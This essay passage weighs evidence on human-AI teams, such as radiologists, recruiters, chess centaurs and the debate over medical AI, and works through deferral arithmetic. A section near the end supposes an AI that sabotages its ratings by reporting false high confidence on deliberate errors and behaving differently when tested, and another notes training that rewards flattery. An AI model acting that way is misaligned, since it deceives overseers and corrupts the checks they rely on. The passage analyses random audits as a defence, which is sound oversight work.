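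Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for a similar effect in the data from the 227 radiologists. He measured how far each radiologist's average confidence was from their average accuracy without the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. That is as large as the average gain, since accuracy across 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. (Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on two broader findings and a different measure of error, which is one reason their average effect was close to zero.)

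This is an association, and it is not very robust. It was no longer statistically clear when Martin used a finer measure of calibration or gave each radiologist equal weight. The average gap is also an imperfect measure of what matters for overrides, because a radiologist with no gap may still not know which answers are wrong.

### Less effort beside a better AI

People may also check a better AI's work less carefully. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and others had no AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". The experiment became known for the more surprising claim that these recruiters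 also made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI.

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, questions that claim. From the published regression results, he calculates how often the recruiters made the right decision about whom to interview:

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
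| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with AI were almost equally accurate. The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions comes from another measure, based on how confident recruiters were in each decision on a scale from 1 to 5, and that difference was only just statistically significant. Collins also points out that recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". They may have responded to this wording instead of the stated accuracy.

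Collins is more inclined to believe the finding about time and effort. But the recruiters' lower effort can't by itself explain why they scored so far below the better AI, because a recruiter who made no effort and accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. The recruiters scored almost 11 points less, so by the override formula they made at least 11 wrong overrides for every 100 applications.

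Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations at the Wharton School, argues that workers put less effort into reviewing an AI's output when they expect to find few errors. A careful reviewer will find an error in one of every four cases if the AI is right 75% of the time, and in about one of every seven if it is right 85% of the time. But people don't always respond this way. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

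### Wanting to contribute

When a system is usually right, people can cause more errors by rejecting its good advice than by accepting its bad advice. Early research on automation mostly examined the second problem, in which people trust a faulty system too much. In flight simulators, experienced pilots made dangerous decisions by following bad advice, and in a mammography study, radiologists missed cancers because detection software gave wrong output.

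The psychologists Rieger, Manzey and their colleagues have studied why people get less out of highly reliable systems than they could. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on this work and calls the result "verschlimmbessern", a German verb for making something worse by trying to improve it. According to the article, researchers have seen this in medicine, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting.

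The article offers three explanations. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and merely approving the AI's answer feels wrong to them. They underestimate the AI even after seeing figures on its accuracy. They also dismiss advice from a machine more readily than the same advice from a person.

The article calls the wish to contribute the most important of the three reasons, but it cites experiments only for the other two. The idea is plausible, particularly where the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, because an overseer who never overrules the AI may look as if they are not doing their job. Researchers could test the idea by varying how responsible people feel for the result and counting their wrong overrides.

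### Whether anyone could have done better

A team can use an AI well and still fail to beat it. If the participants in an experiment have nothing useful to add, or no way to recognise the AI's errors, even an ideal decision maker could only match the AI. That experiment can't show whether people are bad at combining their knowledge with an AI's.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much accuracy could be gained by combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the two sources reached 0.88 and would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Even this modest gain may be more than a perfectly rational radiologist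 could have achieved, because the researchers fitted the model to the reference answers, which radiologists don't have when reading a scan.

Having nothing to gain can explain why a team does no better than the AI, but not why it does worse, because anyone who accepts all of the AI's answers will match its accuracy. The recruiters with the better AI knew it was right in about 85% of cases, so they could have scored about 85% by following it. When people in an experiment know neither the AI's accuracy nor their own, they have less reason to follow it, so doing worse than the AI is weaker evidence of poor judgement.

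### Who should get the final say

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually used the AI. For one finding, a cloudy area in the lung, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI's prediction. The best choice depends on the cost of a missed finding relative to ten dollars of a radiologist's time. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

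When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, they did better without its prediction. If they had correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment, it would have been best to show it to them in many more cases. These results apply to radiologists who see only a probability. The fact-checking experiments showed that people can benefit more from the evidence an AI has found than from its verdict.

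When a hospital's doctors have the final say, the team's answers differ from the AI's only where a doctor overrides it. The hospital can therefore find out whether the doctors improve on the AI by establishing the correct answer for only those cases.

How often people override an AI does not show whether their overrides lower its accuracy. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans with an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all of them. Since the study measured agreement and not accuracy, the drop could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or that they had stopped checking. A rise in the share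 of rejections that were correct would suggest they had learned.

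## What happens to the human contribution as AI improves

Suppose the hospital's AI improves from 90% accuracy to 95% and then to 99%, while the doctor stays at 75%. The doctor can correct only the AI's errors, so the maximum number of correct answers he could add over 1,000 scans falls from 100 to 50 and then to 10. The table shows how the doctor and the AI compare in a yes/no task if their errors are independent.

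| AI accuracy | AI errors | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right | Doctor right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 95% | 50 | 37.5 | 237.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 10 | 7.5 | 247.5 | 3% |

A doctor with the final say beats the first AI only if he is more than 3 times as likely to insist on his answer when he is right as when he is wrong. For the last AI, that ratio has to be more than 33, and few people recognize their own errors that reliably.

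Deferral requires less of the doctor, but the most it can add also shrinks as the AI improves. If he is equally accurate at every level of AI confidence, a confidence threshold could add at most 50 correct answers with the first AI, 25 with the second and 5 with the third.

### Which errors the new version fixes

The actual gain can vanish much sooner than these limits suggest, or last longer. In the original example, the hospital defers 100 scans, of which the AI would get 60 right and the doctor 70. The AI would make 100 errors across all the scans, 40 on those it defers and 60 on those it keeps. Suppose the doctor would be right on all 40 of the deferred errors but only 10 of the 60 others. Both would then be wrong on the remaining 50.

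Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a doctor working with it could catch 50 of them but would make the other 50 himself. A new version that is 95% accurate fixes 50 of the 100 errors. If it fixes the ones the doctor could have caught, he has nothing left to add, but if it fixes the ones they shared, he is as useful as before.

| AI version | AI alone | Scans deferred | AI right on these | Doctor right on these | Team total | Reviews per net corrected error |
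|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 910 | 10 |
| 95%, fixed what the doctor could catch | 950 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 920 | No net correction |
| 95%, fixed shared errors | 950 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 960 | 10 |
| 99%, only shared errors left | 990 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 960 | No net correction |
| 99%, only catchable errors left | 990 | 20 | 12 | 17 | 995 | 4 |

In the second and fourth rows, the hospital should stop deferring scans to the doctor. In the last row, eight of the AI's ten remaining errors are on scans of 20 patients whom the doctor has examined. He adds five correct answers, one for every four scans he reviews. To get this result, the hospital has to defer only these 20 scans. If it kept deferring the original 100, accuracy would fall, because the AI would get 92 of them right and the doctor 70.

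Fixing errors that the AI shared with the doctor preserved the gain only because those errors were on scans the AI kept. If the AI fixes a shared error on a scan it defers, the doctor's lead over the AI on deferred scans shrinks, because the AI is now right about that scan and the doctor is still wrong.

A better AI also makes it harder to learn where people are still useful. To collect 100 of the AI's errors, the hospital has to establish the correct answer for about 1,000 scans when the AI is 90% accurate, and for about 10,000 when it is 99% accurate.

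### Chess teams

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Between 2005 and 2008, players could use any computer they liked in a series of "freestyle" tournaments. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), these human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. The players reported that they and their programs each had relative advantages, although the programs were already superhuman.

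ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports the most famous freestyle result, in which two amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their win suggests that skill with the computers could outweigh skill at chess. It is weaker evidence that a team can beat a computer playing alone, because the amateurs beat other teams.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan made the more relevant comparison, between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from the same years. He used a later chess program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate every move. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often, 85 came from freestyle teams. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. So people probably added something to the programs of the time, but how much depends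 on the measure.

Today's strongest chess programs far exceed Deep Blue, as Ciancarini and Pareschi note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). By 2017, computers alone had surpassed even the best human-computer teams, according to an essay on medical AI described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). If that date is right, people could no longer improve on the best chess computers within 20 years of Kasparov's defeat.

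Shoresh found that humans may still have something to contribute as AI improves. He built simulated chess teams from Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. These teams showed high potential for synergy in principle. Like a large share of cases that only the human gets right, this result means that the weaker player has something to offer, but a real team would still have to recognise when to use it.

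Human-AI teams in chess may be a poor guide to those in medicine. In chess, both partners see the whole board, so the player can help only when the computer makes imperfect use of what it sees, which happens less as programs improve. A doctor may also know something about the patient that is missing from the AI's input. Better image analysis doesn't remove that advantage, although giving the AI the same information might.

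### The dispute in medicine

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic diseases. They expect it to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They write that once AI is consistently better than doctors, doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse.

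Medical Economics describes some of the authors' evidence. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Two authors have a financial interest in the outcome, as Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

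John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations instead of blinded trials, and that some contradict its conclusion. *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a WIRED report, includes Emanuel's reply that the essay forecasts the situation four years from now, and that AI will be far more advanced by then.

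The first objection is fair. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated exams, though the insulin trial involved real patients. It also acknowledges a few recent studies in which doctors matched or outperformed AI.

Whyte cites a contradictory study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. The physician Robert Wachter used a similar study from Oxford to argue that AI does well with a curated set of facts but may fail to draw those facts out of a patient. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's case. A participant who read that a patient had the worst headache of their life might tell the AI only about a bad headache. Real patients would be less likely to make that mistake, although they may still leave out details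 they don't realise are important.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and then recommended treatment. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's, even though the doctors had access to the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises the study because the visits were virtual and mostly concerned simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and because the physicians who judged the recommendations weren't blinded. The AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low.

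Because the AI makes no recommendation in a fifth of cases, someone still has to treat those patients. The study therefore supports deferral, in which the AI decides the cases on which it is confident, more than it supports removing doctors.

The same gap weakens the essay's general argument, which relies on the 2024 meta-analysis. That meta-analysis covers AI advice almost exclusively, so it provides very little evidence on whether a more accurate AI should hand some cases over to the human.

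The essay also predicts that doctors will lose skills as they rely on AI, as researchers have already observed among endoscopists. This would shrink the gain from deferral even if the AI stayed the same. If the doctor's score on the 100 deferred scans fell from 70 to 65, the gain would halve to 5 and each net corrected error would take 20 reviews. Regular practice could instead improve people's skills, as it seems to have done for Google DeepMind's fact-checkers.

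Better diagnoses may not lead to better care either. Narang (2026) quotes a researcher named Rodman on a study in which language models diagnosed well from real clinical data. He says this doesn't mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". In an emergency room, the main decisions are often whom to treat first and whom to admit.

### Uneven abilities

The Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* predicts that people will still be needed to oversee AI even once it is better than people at rating other AI systems' answers. It gives three reasons: AI abilities are uneven, human values change, and people may not be able to trust a very capable AI.

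Many current AI systems have high average scores but do unexpectedly badly on some problems. This justifies human involvement only where someone can identify those problems and people do better on them than the AI. In the follow-up study with GPT-5-mini, people did worse than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident.

In some fields, AI has few weak spots left. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars each. No other model solved the remaining problem, so a second AI could not have raised the score. The person who set that problem knew the answer only because they had started from the solution and worked backwards to the question.

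Chandra and colleagues think physicists still contribute by choosing problems worth solving and by switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard. They base this on their own experience and have not measured it. If they are right, the human contribution has moved from answering questions to choosing them, and a test of accuracy on fixed questions can't measure that contribution.

The DeepMind researchers also suggest that a mixed team may be harder to exploit. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to produce answers that an AI rater approves of, and the rater misjudges 1% of ordinary answers. Training rewards the chatbot for finding answers that the rater wrongly approves, so these errors could become common even though they were rare before training. A person with different weaknesses might catch some of them. This is a better argument for involving people than uneven average accuracy,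 but it is still a hypothesis, and training can exploit human weaknesses too, for example by rewarding flattery.

### Who knows what people value

According to the DeepMind researchers, people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is plausible for a person's own preferences, but it doesn't follow that one person knows what people in general prefer.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. One randomly chosen rater will pick A 70% of the time, the majority of five raters will pick it 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 will pick it 98% of the time. An AI that correctly predicts the majority's preference on 90% of such questions would be more accurate than one rater or the majority of five, but less accurate than the majority of 25.

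If the aim is to match what most people want, a single rater shouldn't overrule a good prediction just because the rater is human. People as a group still have the authority, because their answers determine whether the prediction is right. The researchers accept that AI may become quite good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but they doubt it could do so in completely new ones without consulting anyone. That is a reason to keep asking enough people, especially about new questions, and to check the AI's predictions against their answers.

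A majority view doesn't settle every question of value either. Whether a patient should accept the risks of an operation depends on what that patient wants, even if most people would choose differently.

### Confidence scores from an AI that may mislead

The third reason is that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Deferral is vulnerable to this because the AI's confidence determines which cases people see. The AI could hide a wrong answer by reporting high confidence in it.

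In the fact-checking study, the researchers measured confidence by how often the AI's repeated answers agreed. This prevents an AI from simply stating a false confidence level, but an AI that gave the same wrong answer every time would still score 100%. Good calibration in the past doesn't rule this out, particularly if the AI behaves differently when tested.

Suppose an AI keeps 900 of 1,000 scans and deliberately gives confident wrong answers on ten of the 900. This lowers its accuracy on all 1,000 scans by only one percentage point, so its confidence may still look well calibrated. If the hospital checks a random 90 of the 900, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten.

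Even once the scan has been found, someone has to recognise the error. A doctor who is right 75% of the time would wrongly disagree with the AI on about 20 of the 90 scans, so one justified disagreement wouldn't stand out. The hospital would need a more reliable check, such as a panel of specialists or a follow-up test.

Distrust of the AI is therefore a good reason for random checks that it can't influence, but a much weaker reason to let a less accurate person decide ordinary cases. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that people can also scheme and sabotage, but note that institutions have far more experience guarding against this in people than in AI.

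### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons need correct answers to score against, and experts usually supply them. When an AI becomes more accurate than those experts, some of its correct answers will be marked as errors.

This happened in the physics test, where Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases.

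Even a few mistakes in the answer key matter a lot when the AI is very accurate. The table assumes a yes/no task in which the key is wrong on 1% of cases, independently of the AI's errors.

| AI's true accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Share of these that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 95% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50% |

Half of the most accurate AI's apparent errors are correct answers, so someone who studied them to find out where people could help would often be looking at the experts' mistakes.

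A faulty answer key can reverse a decision about deferral. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 hard scans and the doctor on 85. The experts who write the key make the same mistake as the doctor on ten scans that the AI reads correctly. The AI's score then falls to 80 and the doctor's rises to 95. The hospital would conclude that the doctor is 15 points better and defer these scans to him, which would cause five more errors than relying on the AI.

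Checking the key only where the AI disagrees with it can introduce a different bias, because these checks can raise the AI's score but never lower it. Nobody looks for cases where the AI and the key agree on a wrong answer. This bias was probably small in the physics test, where the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. In a yes/no task, two wrong answers always match, so researchers should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the AI and the key agree.

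The DeepMind researchers reviewed some of the answers in their fact-checking key and found them very accurate, but they expect good answer keys to become harder to obtain as AI improves. Medical researchers can sometimes wait for an outcome instead of relying on expert opinion, as they did in the British mammography study. Some moral questions may have no accepted answer key.

### Accountability and consent

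The DeepMind researchers write that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". That conclusion holds only if accuracy is the only reason to have a person decide.

Doctors' organisations also give other reasons. The AMA has adopted policies that call transparency, accountability and physician oversight essential wherever AI is used in patient care. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want "to be treated by an LLM" in the emergency room. That question is about what patients want, so evidence that the AI is more accurate doesn't fully answer it.

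Patients may reasonably choose a human doctor even if the doctor makes more mistakes, as long as they know how many more. If the AI is right on 99% of scans and giving a doctor the final say lowers that to 97%, human control adds 20 errors per 1,000 scans. Wachter argues that doctors offer much besides diagnosis and choice of treatment, and that patients will continue to value it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these benefits have to outweigh the harm from less accurate decisions. But a doctor who can't overrule the AI's reading of a scan can still explain the diagnosis, comfort the patient and discuss what the patient wants.

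Accountability doesn't require a doctor to decide every case. Someone at the hospital can be responsible for choosing the AI, setting the threshold for deferral, ordering random checks and handling complaints. A doctor who must sign hundreds of AI reports without time to check them has legal responsibility but little real control.

Epocrates points out that regulation and liability rules still assume a supervising human, and that there is no payment category for care delivered without a clinician. Until that changes, a hospital may have to keep a doctor in charge of cases that the AI would decide more accurately alone.
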